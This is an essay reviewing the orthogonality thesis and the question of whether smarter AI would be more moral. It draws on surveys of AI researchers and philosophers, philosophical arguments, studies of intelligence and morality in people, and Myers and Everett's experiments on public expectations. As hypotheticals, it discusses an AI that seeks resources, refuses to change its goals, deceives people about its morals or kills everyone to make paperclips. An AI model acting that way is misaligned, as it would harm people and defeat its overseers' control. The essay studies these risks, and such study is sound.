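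The difference matters because many things are possible that nobody expects. One commenter on the post borrowed an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that people could in principle give cars any goals, but knowing this barely helps us predict the goals cars will actually have. Sasha suggests several reasons why intelligence and good values might go together in practice. The most important is that nearly all developers want their AI to be compatible with human life. If giving it suitable values is no harder than giving it any others, most advanced systems will have them.

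Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the possibility claim is the real thesis, and that it is a mistake to conclude from it alone that alignment is hard. He thought few experts made that mistake. Experts also rely on instrumental convergence and on evidence that training can give an AI goals its developers didn't intend. Another reader then wrote that, before reading the post, they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned.

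Commenters also disagreed about instrumental convergence. Sasha observed that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses the computing power it is given but never tries to get more, and that brilliant physicists rarely try to amass resources. Another commenter replied that AlphaZero is not intelligent enough for the argument to apply, and that evolution shaped human motives in ways that need not hold for AI. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that neither AlphaZero nor humans provide much evidence for the argument.

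Sasha is right about the logic. Picking an AI's goals at random from all possible goals would almost certainly be bad for people, but developers don't do that. To show that AI is likely to be dangerous, someone has to show that attempts to give it good goals are likely to fail. Bostrom says little about this in his 2012 paper. He suggests that an AI that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that depends on the method, and he was writing before companies trained AI on vast amounts of human text.

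Myers and Everett run into the same difficulty. They accept that intelligence and morality may be correlated in practice, but write that knowing how intelligent an AI is should tell us nothing about its goals. The two statements can't both be true of the same group of systems. If the more capable systems on the market tend to be better behaved, then learning that one of them is more capable is some evidence that it behaves well. The thesis therefore doesn't show that participants were wrong to rate a more intelligent AI as more moral, only that they would be wrong to treat intelligence as a guarantee or to assume the connection would hold if developers stopped working on safety.

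### What AI researchers know and accept

Many people who work on AI don't know these arguments well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. In the survey, 47 per cent said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 21 per cent said the same of instrumental convergence, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. The abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. Field did not ask about the orthogonality thesis.

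People can accept a conclusion without knowing the name of the argument for it. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that "self-preservation and control drives" will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. This statement is close but not identical to instrumental convergence, since Bostrom avoids the word "drive". He notes that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Someone who agreed with Field's statement may have been imagining a survival instinct, which the argument does not require.

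Field's respondents differed more on whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Overall, 35 per cent agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Of all respondents, 37 per cent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. People who believe this can reject the argument at an earlier step, because both of Bostrom's theses concern agents that have goals. One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are "orthogonal", meaning that today's language models are knowledgeable but have no motivations.

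Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (-0.23). Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments rather than unconvinced by them. It is equally possible that people who already worry about AI read more about safety. Field also recruited most of the survey's safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, whose members would tend to be both well informed and worried. During the survey, participants read one of four short texts, including a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their opinions barely changed. This counts somewhat against Field's explanation, although a short passage is a weak test and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

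Much larger surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10 per cent of those invited responded. Of the researchers, 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety. Asked about the next thirty years, 46 per cent said a powerful AI with badly set goals was a cause for substantial or extreme concern, and 83 per cent said the same about AI making false information easier to spread.

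The 46 per cent figure is the closest of these results to the fear behind the paperclip example, but it does not measure agreement with the orthogonality thesis. A researcher could accept the thesis and still feel little concern because they trust developers to set AI's goals well.

AI Impacts' best-known question is less directly related to this subject. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a median answer of 5 per cent in the 2023 round, and the median in the latest round was 10 per cent. The question doesn't specify how AI would cause this outcome, so researchers who fear that people will use AI to make weapons may give the same answer as those who fear an AI with bad goals.

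Few of these results allow a fair comparison with the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event, asked a version of the extinction question beforehand, gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. But these people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the wording was slightly different. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio also reports, allows a better comparison. In the United States, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years.

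This difference doesn't show that experts expect AI systems to have better values, since AI's effect on a country also depends on things like jobs and how people use the technology. To find out whether experts are less likely than the public to infer morality from intelligence, researchers would have to give experts the same descriptions of OmegaAI and ask for the same ratings.

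## The argument that greater intelligence brings better values

Some philosophers have argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover what is right and then want to do it, which is much the same belief that Myers and Everett found among their participants. Other writers argue from history that humans have behaved more ethically as they have become more intelligent. The philosophical argument could be sound even if human behavior had not improved, and the historical one doesn't need any particular theory of what morality is.

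### From moral truth to moral behaviour

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), sets out the philosophical argument, which he takes from Häggström, before rejecting it. It runs as follows:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. This is moral realism.
2. It is possible to know these truths, and a superintelligent AI would know them.
3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated to do it. This is motivational internalism.
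4. A superintelligent AI would therefore be motivated to act morally.

According to this argument, it is a fact that nobody should build the factory that would poison a river, and a superintelligent AI would work this out and so have a motive not to build it. That motive depends on internalism, without which the AI might know that building the factory was wrong and not care. If realism were false, the AI might still act faithfully on its moral beliefs, but there would be no moral truth for them to match.

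Anti-realists deny the first premise. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, for example, held that values do not exist, so a better reasoner would have none to find. A moral realist can still deny the second premise, because some moral truths might be impossible to discover by reasoning. Two very intelligent agents could each remove every contradiction from their beliefs and still disagree about right and wrong if they started from different assumptions.

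Externalists deny the third premise. They think a person can sincerely judge that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, and they often cite psychopaths as an example. Many internalists accept only a weaker version of it, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, though other desires can outweigh that motivation. An AI might not meet those conditions.

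Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the strongest version of internalism is true. He gives the example of an ethics professor who writes excellent papers about duty but feels no motivation to act on them. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say he isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and gives no reason to expect the professor to behave better. An AI could likewise write that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

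A defender could reply that such an AI lacks real moral knowledge, and so is not superintelligent in every respect. But the defender would then have to explain why an AI needs moral knowledge to outwit people. Dung also argues that what the professor lacks has nothing to do with intelligence.

### How many philosophers accept the premises

The PhilPapers survey, the largest poll of professional philosophers, covers both realism and internalism. Dung quotes the 2020 results for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. About 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but they were divided on motivation, with 41 per cent favouring internalism and 45 per cent externalism.

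These totals do not show how many people hold both views. The share could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent, and would be 27 per cent if the two views were unrelated. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the share below 27 per cent.

An online forum post, *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?*, tries to count directly how many hold this combination of views. It used a script to collect philosophers' public answers from an earlier round of the survey, leaving out anyone who had answered "other" to any of three questions. It counted everyone else as accepting the orthogonality thesis unless they were moral realists, internalists and cognitivists (who believe that moral judgements are statements of fact). By this method, 66 per cent accept the thesis and the other 34 per cent hold the views that the argument needs.

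None of these philosophers had answered a question about AI, and Bostrom had not yet named the thesis. Readers of the post found errors in both directions. Some philosophers who hold all three views probably had only humans in mind, and would accept that a machine could be brilliant and amoral. One reader said this was his own position. Other philosophers may reject the thesis for reasons unrelated to moral realism, as Nick Land does. A third reader objected that, even if a correct morality exists, a powerful AI need not come to believe in it. The author conceded several of these points and suggested that the true figure could be anything from 50 to 80 per cent. That range is also a guess, but both sets of figures suggest that only a minority of philosophers hold all three views.

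### Virtue, reason and consistency

The idea that knowledge makes people good is much older than these surveys. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong. He says people choose badly because a nearby pleasure looks larger than a distant harm, and that anyone who could measure both correctly would choose well. If he is right, an excellent forecaster should also be an excellent person. But he assumes that everyone aims at what is good and misses it only through ignorance. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could foresee every consequence of its actions and would still choose whatever produced the most paperclips.

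Kant based moral agency on rationality. He thought a rational agent could ask whether it would be willing for everyone to act on the same principle. Someone who borrows money without intending to repay it could not accept this, because if everyone did the same, nobody would lend. This kind of reasoning goes beyond instrumental rationality, which only finds the means to a goal, because it can also rule a goal out. A supporter of the orthogonality thesis can agree that an AI that reasoned this way and acted on its conclusions would behave well, but still think that an AI that didn't do both could be dangerous.

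The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from much less. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applies his argument to AI. In simplified form, any agent must reason like this:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least by my own standards.
3. I cannot pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
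5. I must therefore claim a right to them.
6. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant it to every other such agent.

Gewirth called the result the principle of generic consistency, and an agent that denies it contradicts itself. Kornai notes that the third step resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence, since both start from what an agent needs whatever its goal is. Bostrom infers that an AI would try to secure those things for itself, while Gewirth infers that it must respect other agents who need them too.

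The fifth step is the hardest to accept. An AI that needs electricity has a reason to obtain it, but it doesn't have to believe that anyone is obliged to supply it. If it never claims a right for itself, it can refuse to grant one to others without contradicting itself. Gewirth anticipated this objection and answered it at length, but many philosophers remain unconvinced. Kornai quotes one, Kai Nielsen, who thought the argument had to contain a mistake and that the task was to find it. Because the full version is 380 pages long, Kornai proposes turning it into a formal proof that a computer can check. If the proof succeeded, he says, it would override the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to understand it.

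Kornai wants ethics to bind AI as geometry does. No AI, however intelligent, can square the circle with a ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. The comparison is flawed because a theorem in geometry limits what an agent can do, while Gewirth's principle, if true, limits only what it can do without contradicting itself. Kornai admits that people function perfectly well while contradicting themselves. He also worries that an AI might not recognise humans as agents, and so might harm them with as little hesitation as most people have about poisoning termites.

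Myers and Everett cite a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Mark Waser for the claim that Gewirth's principle would lead AI systems to converge on certain moral systems. Waser summarises the paper differently in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Waser, 2009), where he says ethical action is an "attractor" for goal-driven systems, meaning a pattern of behaviour they tend to settle into. He blames human wrongdoing on limited foresight and intelligence, which is close to Socrates' view. The blog Multiverse According to Ben (2008) explains the attractor in terms of survival, saying that a society is unlikely to last unless it adopts some form of cooperation.

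This is a good reason to expect cooperation among agents that need one another, but a much weaker reason to expect it from a superintelligent AI with no serious rivals, the case that most worries Bostrom. Waser also relies on more than problem-solving ability. He proposes redefining intelligence as "the ability and desire to live and work together in an inclusive community", and says that an AI with this kind of intelligence would pose no existential risk. That may well be true, but only because the definition already includes good values.

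### Could an AI be clever about everything except its goals?

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that our ability to imagine a paperclip maximiser proves very little. We can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who is right about everything except evolution, and a few clever creationists fit that description, but we would still expect an AI vastly more intelligent than any human to accept evolution. The author thinks such an AI would likewise realise that paperclips are not worth pursuing. The post also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that a paperclip maximiser would have to master moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use that knowledge to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but does not think it is obvious.

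The comparison with evolution works only if wanting paperclips is a mistake in the way that denying evolution is. Fossils can show that a creationist is wrong, but no observation could show that an agent is wrong to want paperclips unless there are moral truths for it to discover. The argument therefore depends on moral realism, which the author considers about 85 per cent likely. After allowing for other objections, the author gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds of being true. The author is right that imagining a machine does not make it likely, but Armstrong's oracle argument also describes how someone might build one.

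Other philosophers argue that the ability to question goals comes with general intelligence. Müller and Cannon, whom Dung discusses, reason that because humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung agrees that it could question its goals but doubts that it would have a motive to, because an AI that wanted paperclips would expect fewer of them if it changed its goal.

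Humans sometimes change their deepest goals, which counts against this reply. Dung suggests that they may not change the most basic ones, such as the drives to eat and breathe. This is not entirely convincing, since hunger strikers override the drive to eat for the sake of a cause. He also suggests that training may fix an AI's goals through a process separate from its reasoning, even if nothing similar happens in humans.

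Dung says that to change his mind, opponents would have to show that an AI cannot learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. He thinks the evidence so far from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing a numerical reward, favours the view that abilities and goals are independent. Researchers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including game points collected by moving in circles for ever. He says it is an open question whether an AI could learn the full range of real-world skills from an equally arbitrary reward.

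Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, developers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. He claims only that the two abilities might normally develop together, not that every superintelligence would be moral. Such a link would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis but would make the thesis much less alarming, provided that the AI also cared about the moral considerations it noticed.

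### Have more intelligent agents been more ethical?

The economist Scott Sumner thinks greater intelligence has tended to make agents more ethical, and he is cautiously optimistic that this pattern will continue when AI becomes smarter than humans. He discussed the ethics of superintelligent AI in a recorded debate, Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), and in a separate conversation with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares.

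*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a reply on Bayesian Investor's personal blog, divides the argument into two predictions. The first is that the agents who dominate the future will cooperate with each other, using ethics at least as advanced as ours. The blogger considers this more than 90 per cent likely. The second, for which the evidence is weaker, is that they will include humans in that cooperation.

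People have extended moral concern to more and more groups, but they measure this progress by their current moral standards, so a passing fashion would look like progress while it lasted. Rising incomes and longer lives are easier to verify than moral progress. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* compares how people treat cats and chickens. Most people know about the ethical objections to factory farming, but cost seems to influence their behavior more than any new moral insight does. The blogger's impression is that wealth has improved the treatment of animals slightly and intelligence has not. If this is right, an AI's treatment of humans might depend on how many resources it took to be kind to them.

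*Further thoughts on AI ethics* (Bayesian Investor, 2025) discusses a more provocative version of the argument, in which Sumner imagines that Nazis had built a superintelligent AI. Sumner thinks that an AI that escaped their control would have more empathy for Jews than one that shared their values, and that a wiser AI might correct our own moral mistakes in the same way. An AI aligned with its makers is not necessarily moral, but the example does not show that an AI free of Nazi values would acquire better ones. The blogger thinks the outcome would probably depend on whether the AI could find contradictions in Nazi morality.

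The blogger also tests Sumner's view against the case of psychopaths. The view implies that psychopaths are incapable of empathy because something is missing from their thinking, but the blogger replies that they can empathise when it suits them and usually choose not to. The blogger's source for this is an answer from Perplexity, an AI search tool, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence against Sumner.

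Aaronson offers the historical example that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. As Dung recounts it, most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception. But many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and had urgent reasons to leave that required no superior moral insight. A fairer test would compare scientists with other people who faced the same dangers.

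### Intelligence and morality in people

Research on living people offers more systematic but mixed evidence. Kornai mentions the well-known finding that people with higher IQs are less likely to be criminals, and that the same pattern appears across states. This seems to favour Sumner, but there are other explanations. Intelligent people may be better at avoiding arrest, and they tend to have better-paid alternatives to crime. They may also see more clearly that prison would ruin their plans. A person who obeys the law for that reason is being instrumentally rational, and might behave very differently if nobody could punish them.

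Studies that ask people about their values give this argument less support. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two British studies by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh. Participants filled in a questionnaire about six "moral foundations" (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) and took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. In the first study, 463 of the 802 participants returned about two weeks later for the reasoning tests. The second study, which the researchers pre-registered, tested 857 new participants in a single session.

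In both studies, people with higher scores endorsed all six foundations less strongly, and the pattern was the same for men and women. The associations were modest, so many intelligent participants must still have cared a lot about these values. Endorsing loyalty, authority and purity less strongly is not obviously a moral failing, since many people think those values can do harm. Weaker endorsement of care and equality is harder to reconcile with the idea that intelligence makes people kinder.

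The questionnaire measures how strongly people say they hold a value, not how they treat others or how well they judge a difficult case. People who reason carefully may also be less willing to agree with any general statement, which would lower their scores on all six foundations. The studies don't show that intelligence causes the difference, either. People with weaker moral intuitions might be drawn to intellectual work that improves their results on intelligence tests.

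Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, reports contrasting results from a much larger study of more than 15,000 Australian adults. Those with higher intelligence were more likely to endorse benevolence, universalism and self-direction, and less likely to value security, tradition and conformity. The British and Australian results may not conflict if intelligent people endorse most values less strongly but rank kindness higher relative to their other values.

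Studies of moral dilemmas have not settled whether more intelligent people are more moral. In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) conducted three studies of sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. Intelligence was unrelated to how willing participants were to judge by the outcome. Even a clear link would have been hard to interpret, because philosophers disagree about the right answer. The same difficulty affects other research on the question, since researchers cannot say who is more moral without taking some position on morality. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research since 1941, notes that some psychologists study moral reasoning, while others study behaviour or emotion. It also criticises the way many of the studies chose their participants and measured intelligence.

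When intelligence predicts people's attitudes, the link often depends on their circumstances. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people with higher childhood intelligence scores tended to become more socially progressive, but this depended heavily on whether they attended college. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* describes research that found people with higher cognitive ability tend to trust others more, but this link is much weaker in poorer countries. The researchers suggest that intelligent people in harsh surroundings have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is beneficial. Neither progressive views nor trust is the same as morality, but both findings suggest that what people learn from their surroundings affects how they use their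 intelligence.

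## Whether people expect better motives or only better moral understanding

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept that a smarter AI may understand morality better, but they deny that we can rely on intelligence to make it care about people. The public therefore disagrees with AI safety researchers only if it expects a smarter AI to have better motives.

Myers and Everett use the example of an intelligent psychopath. Such a person might live by defrauding lonely widowers. He would know what a promise means to other people, foresee how much the loss will hurt, and be able to explain to a court why fraud is wrong. If he became much more intelligent, he would do all of this better, and he would probably defraud more widowers. His moral competence would have increased without any change in his moral motivation.

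Researchers cannot tell from a single question about how "moral" an AI is whether people expect it to have better motives or only better moral understanding. Philosophers call morality a "thick" concept because the word both describes and evaluates, and part of what it describes takes intelligence. A participant in the earlier experiments who thought that OmegaAI had become like the psychopath, better informed but no kinder, could honestly have raised its morality rating. Myers and Everett designed Studies 2a, 2b and 3 to find out whether participants also expected better motives. Participants who did would not necessarily be rejecting the strict form of the thesis, since Myers and Everett note that the public is unlikely to have views on such a technical argument.

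### Two sets of questions

The three experiments had 1,080 participants. About half read about OmegaAI, and the rest read about Tom, the human character. Study 2a compared separate groups, Study 2b used the augmentation design, and participants in Study 3 used the sliders to rate how much the breakthrough had changed each trait.

All three experiments defined intelligence narrowly as instrumental rationality, or skill at achieving any goal. However, Myers and Everett added this definition to the earlier stories without changing anything else, so participants in Study 2b probably still read that the breakthrough had improved the agent's ability to acquire knowledge. Some may therefore have kept the broader meaning in mind.

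Myers and Everett measured moral competence with three questions, on knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining or justifying actions. They measured moral motivation with three more, on avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They averaged each set of answers into an index.

### Results for the AI and the human

Participants expected the more intelligent agent, whether AI or human, to have both better motives and better moral understanding. For Studies 2a and 2b, the table shows average ratings on the 7-point scale, with the less intelligent agent first. For Study 3, it shows the average expected change on a slider from -50 to +50.

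| Study | Agent | Moral competence | Cohen's d | Moral motivation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | OmegaAI | 2.08, 4.01 | 1.55 | 2.77, 4.03 | 0.89 |
| 2a | Tom | 3.05, 5.64 | 2.50 | 3.79, 4.65 | 0.88 |
| 2b | OmegaAI | 2.22, 4.73 | 1.52 | 2.76, 4.51 | 1.07 |
| 2b | Tom | 3.22, 5.63 | 1.54 | 3.94, 4.78 | 0.56 |
| 3 | OmegaAI | +19.45 | 1.25 | +14.19 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Tom | +19.19 | 1.23 | +11.81 | 0.89 |

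Competence rose more than motivation in every row, as one would expect if participants understood the difference between the two. But the increase in the AI's motivation was still large by the usual standards, at 1.26 points between separate groups and 1.75 points when the same people answered twice. Demand effects might explain some of the extra half point, but they could hardly explain the difference between separate groups.

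In Study 3, participants moved the motivation sliders to 14 on average, about a third of the 43 points by which they thought the AI's intelligence had increased. Someone who thought that intelligence had no bearing on motives would have left the sliders at zero.

Individual answers varied widely around that average (standard deviation 15.45). Myers and Everett do not report how many participants expected the AI's motives to stay the same or get worse, but if the answers followed a bell curve, it would have been roughly 18 per cent. Participants who thought the AI had gained more intelligence expected only slightly more improvement in its motives than the others did, with a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.34 for competence. Familiarity with AI made no significant difference to the expected change, whether it was measured by participants' ratings of their own knowledge or by the Pew quiz.

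Participants seem to have found it easier to imagine a highly intelligent man with a psychopath's mix of moral understanding and no matching concern for others than to imagine a highly intelligent AI like that. AI safety researchers, however, worry about that combination in AI. In Study 2a, participants gave the highly intelligent Tom 5.64 for competence but only 4.65 for motivation, while they gave the highly intelligent AI 4.01 and 4.03. The pattern in Study 2b was similar, with a gap of 0.85 for Tom and 0.22 for the AI. The two indices use different questions, so equal scores need not mean equal amounts of each trait.

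It is less clear whether people draw the inference about motives more strongly for AI than for humans. In Study 2b, the AI's motivation rose about twice as much as Tom's (1.75 points against 0.84). The difference between the two agents was not significant in Study 2a or Study 3, and the Bayes factor of 0.38 in Study 3 slightly favours no difference. Tom's starting point probably matters, because participants rated his motivation at 3.94, close to the middle of the scale, when he had very low intelligence. They apparently assumed that an ordinary person cares about others to some extent however unintelligent he is, which left less room for the pill to raise his motivation.

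### Level with the average person

Participants also compared the agent's moral motivation with that of an average person, on a scale from -3 to 3. In Study 2a, the AI with very low intelligence scored -1.28 and the highly intelligent one scored -0.03, about the same as the average person. In Study 2b, the AI's score rose from -1.26 to 0.35. With 170 participants, the margin of error is about ±0.22, so the 0.35 is unlikely to be above zero by chance. Tom still scored higher than the AI after his intelligence increased, at 0.41 in Study 2a and 0.57 in Study 2b.

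In the six earlier experiments, by contrast, the highly intelligent AI always scored below a human, and its best result was -0.54. The difference probably comes from the questions, not from participants becoming more generous towards AI. Participants were earlier asked how moral the agent was, while these questions were about harm, help and fairness. A person may doubt that any machine can be moral in the full sense and still expect it to avoid harm, help people and treat them alike.

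The more specific questions are arguably the better guide to what people think about safety, because safety depends less on whether a machine deserves to be called moral than on whether it will give weight to people's interests when it acts. Participants thought a superintelligent AI would be about as well disposed toward people as the average person is. This is not a very high standard for a system that could be far more powerful than any individual, but it is higher than the earlier experiments suggested.

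The size of the increase is harder to interpret because all three experiments started with an AI of very low intelligence, which may seem too simple to have any motives. On the 7-point scale, participants who thought OmegaAI had no motives and those who thought it had bad ones would both have answered "not at all". Part of the increase may therefore reflect a belief that the AI had become able to care about something, rather than that it had become good.

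No experiment measured moral motivation in an AI that started at ChatGPT's level. In Pilot C, which used that starting point, the general morality rating rose by only a quarter of a point, and the increase in motivation might be similarly small.

### How well the index measures motivation

The fairness question is the weakest of the three. It is about how motivated the agent is to be unbiased and impartial, but a machine can seem impartial without having any motives. A calculator, for example, gives everyone the same answer. Participants may have considered OmegaAI fair because it has no relatives, grudges or career to bias it. Some may also have taken "unbiased" to mean accurate, and expected a more intelligent AI to be more accurate.

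Fairness alone is very unlikely to explain the results. If the other two answers had stayed the same in Study 2b, the fairness rating would have had to rise by 5.25 points, on a scale with a range of six, to raise the motivation index by 1.75 points. In Study 2a it would have had to rise by 3.78 points, nearly as much as perceived intelligence did. It is more plausible to assume that participants treated fairness as a kind of competence and that it rose as much as the competence index did. The other two answers would then still have risen by an average of 0.9 points in Study 2a, 1.4 in Study 2b and 11.6 on the sliders in Study 3. These are calculations from the published averages, not measured results.

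Neither the article nor its supplement gives results for the individual questions. Everett's public deposit contains a codebook and a data file for each experiment, so other researchers could check whether the increase remains when the fairness question is excluded.

Answers to the three motivation questions also agreed less closely than answers to the competence questions. Cronbach's alpha measures this agreement, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum for averaging the answers. For motivation, alpha was 0.78 in Study 2a, above 0.75 in Study 2b and 0.69 in Study 3, compared with 0.81 for competence in Study 3. With three questions, an alpha of 0.69 implies an average correlation between the answers of about 0.43.

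The lower alpha in Study 3 doesn't undermine the finding that ratings rose, because random inconsistency makes an effect harder to detect but doesn't push the average in one direction. It does make it less certain that "moral motivation" is the right name for what rose. A participant might have expected the AI to become much fairer but no more eager to help, and the average would hide this. The lower alpha may also be partly due to the study's design. In Study 2a, some participants read about a very unintelligent agent and others about a brilliant one, which would push all three answers up or down together and so raise alpha. Everyone in Study 3 read about the same increase in intelligence.

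A deeper difficulty is what it means to call a machine "motivated" or "concerned". Myers and Everett argue that common training methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, teach it to comply with human preferences but don't give it an intrinsic concern for human welfare. They conclude that participants may have credited AI with more than its engineering justifies. But participants may have meant only that OmegaAI would act as if it cared, much as people say a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm.

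The looser meaning is enough to create the safety problem. An AI can behave well without feelings if it reliably gives weight to people's interests, even when nobody is checking. A participant who expects more intelligence to make an AI act this way is still relying on intelligence to supply good goals. The belief would be harmless only if the participant meant that the AI would get better at imitating concern, which the psychopath can also do. None of the questions distinguished between these meanings.

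### The kind of morality people expect

People who expect an AI to have good motives may not expect it to share their morality. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 British participants on AI systems that give ethical advice. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, counting everyone's welfare equally. Utilitarianism can permit harming one person to save several, and can require someone to help distant strangers before their own family.

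In one experiment, 1,030 people read advice on two dilemmas. One was about harming someone for the greater good, such as smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding the people hiding with it. The other was about helping strangers, such as whether a woman should spend a week rebuilding houses or keep her lonely, housebound mother company. Some participants read that the advisors were human and others that they were AI. Participants' surprise at the advice suggested that they expected more utilitarian advice from AI than from humans.

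A later experiment approached the expectation from the other direction. The 377 participants read about a man who must kill a randomly chosen colleague to stop a bomb from killing five others. They saw recommendations from four advisors without being told which were human:

- One always recommended the killing.
- One always rejected it.
- One changed from rejecting to recommending it when the number of people saved rose to about 1,000.
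- One made the same change when the man became a woman, which should make no moral difference.

When asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 per cent of participants chose the one that always recommended the killing, about twice the share expected from guessing. When asked which was most likely to be human, they most often chose the one that always rejected the killing, at 38.2 per cent.

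This result depended partly on which advisors participants could choose from. In a smaller experiment with 189 people, none of the advisors was consistently utilitarian, and participants thought the one that changed its mind for an irrelevant reason was most likely to be an AI. People can evidently picture an AI as erratic as well as coldly calculating, though they favoured the calculating advisor when it was an option.

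Participants did not welcome the kind of morality they expected from AI. They had less trust in advisors who recommended killing someone as a means of saving others, even after Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. This distrust applied to human advisors too, and in one experiment it was stronger for them after accounting for agreement. Participants also trusted AI advisors less than human advisors who gave the same advice. Even when they agreed with an AI's recommendation, they were less confident that they would agree with its next one than they were with a human advisor.

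These expectations make a high score for moral motivation harder to interpret. A participant who imagined OmegaAI as a utilitarian could reasonably rate it as very impartial and strongly motivated to help others, yet be horrified by what it might do to the baby. The same participant might give it a low score for concern with avoiding harm, and such mixed answers would help explain why responses to the three motivation questions were less consistent with one another. Nobody has tested this, because participants who rated OmegaAI's motives did not say which moral principles they thought it would follow.

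The advisor experiments also did not vary the AI's intelligence. They show that people expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans, but not whether people expect it to become more utilitarian as it gets smarter. Researchers could test this by asking participants to predict OmegaAI's advice on the same dilemmas before and after its breakthrough. If participants predicted more utilitarian advice after the breakthrough, some of the improvement they expect in its motives would be a shift towards a morality that many of them distrust.

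## Why people make the inference, and what the experiments cannot show

Myers and Everett asked participants for ratings but not for their reasons, so any explanation of why people expect a smarter AI to be more moral has to be inferred from the pattern of the ratings. They discuss three possibilities. The expectation may be a halo effect. People may believe that intelligence and morality go together in humans and apply the same belief to AI. They may also trust developers to build AI for good ends, and so expect a more advanced AI to behave better.

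Ratings of Tom, the human character in the five main studies, help distinguish between these explanations because Tom has no developers and a belief about humans applies to him directly.

### How intelligence changed ratings of a human

Studies 1a and 1b described Tom in much the same way as OmegaAI, except that in Study 1b his intelligence came from a pill, not a breakthrough in machine learning. The table compares his average ratings with OmegaAI's and lists the less intelligent version first.

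| Study | Agent | Intelligence (1 to 7) | Morality (1 to 7) | Cohen's d for morality | Morality compared with an average person (-3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Tom | 2.36, 6.65 | 4.25, 4.85 | 0.64 | -0.12, 0.60 |
| 1a | OmegaAI | 2.25, 6.24 | 2.55, 3.49 | 0.76 | -1.51, -0.76 |
| 1b | Tom | 2.24, 6.42 | 3.99, 4.22 | 0.17 | -0.20, 0.19 |
| 1b | OmegaAI | 2.35, 5.77 | 2.43, 3.54 | 0.78 | -1.62, -0.54 |

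In Study 1a, high intelligence raised morality ratings about equally for Tom and the AI. The highly intelligent Tom scored 0.60 points higher than the unintelligent one, and the highly intelligent AI scored 0.94 points higher. The difference between these increases could be due to chance (p = .16). When participants compared each agent with an average person, the effects were almost identical, at 0.72 and 0.75 points.

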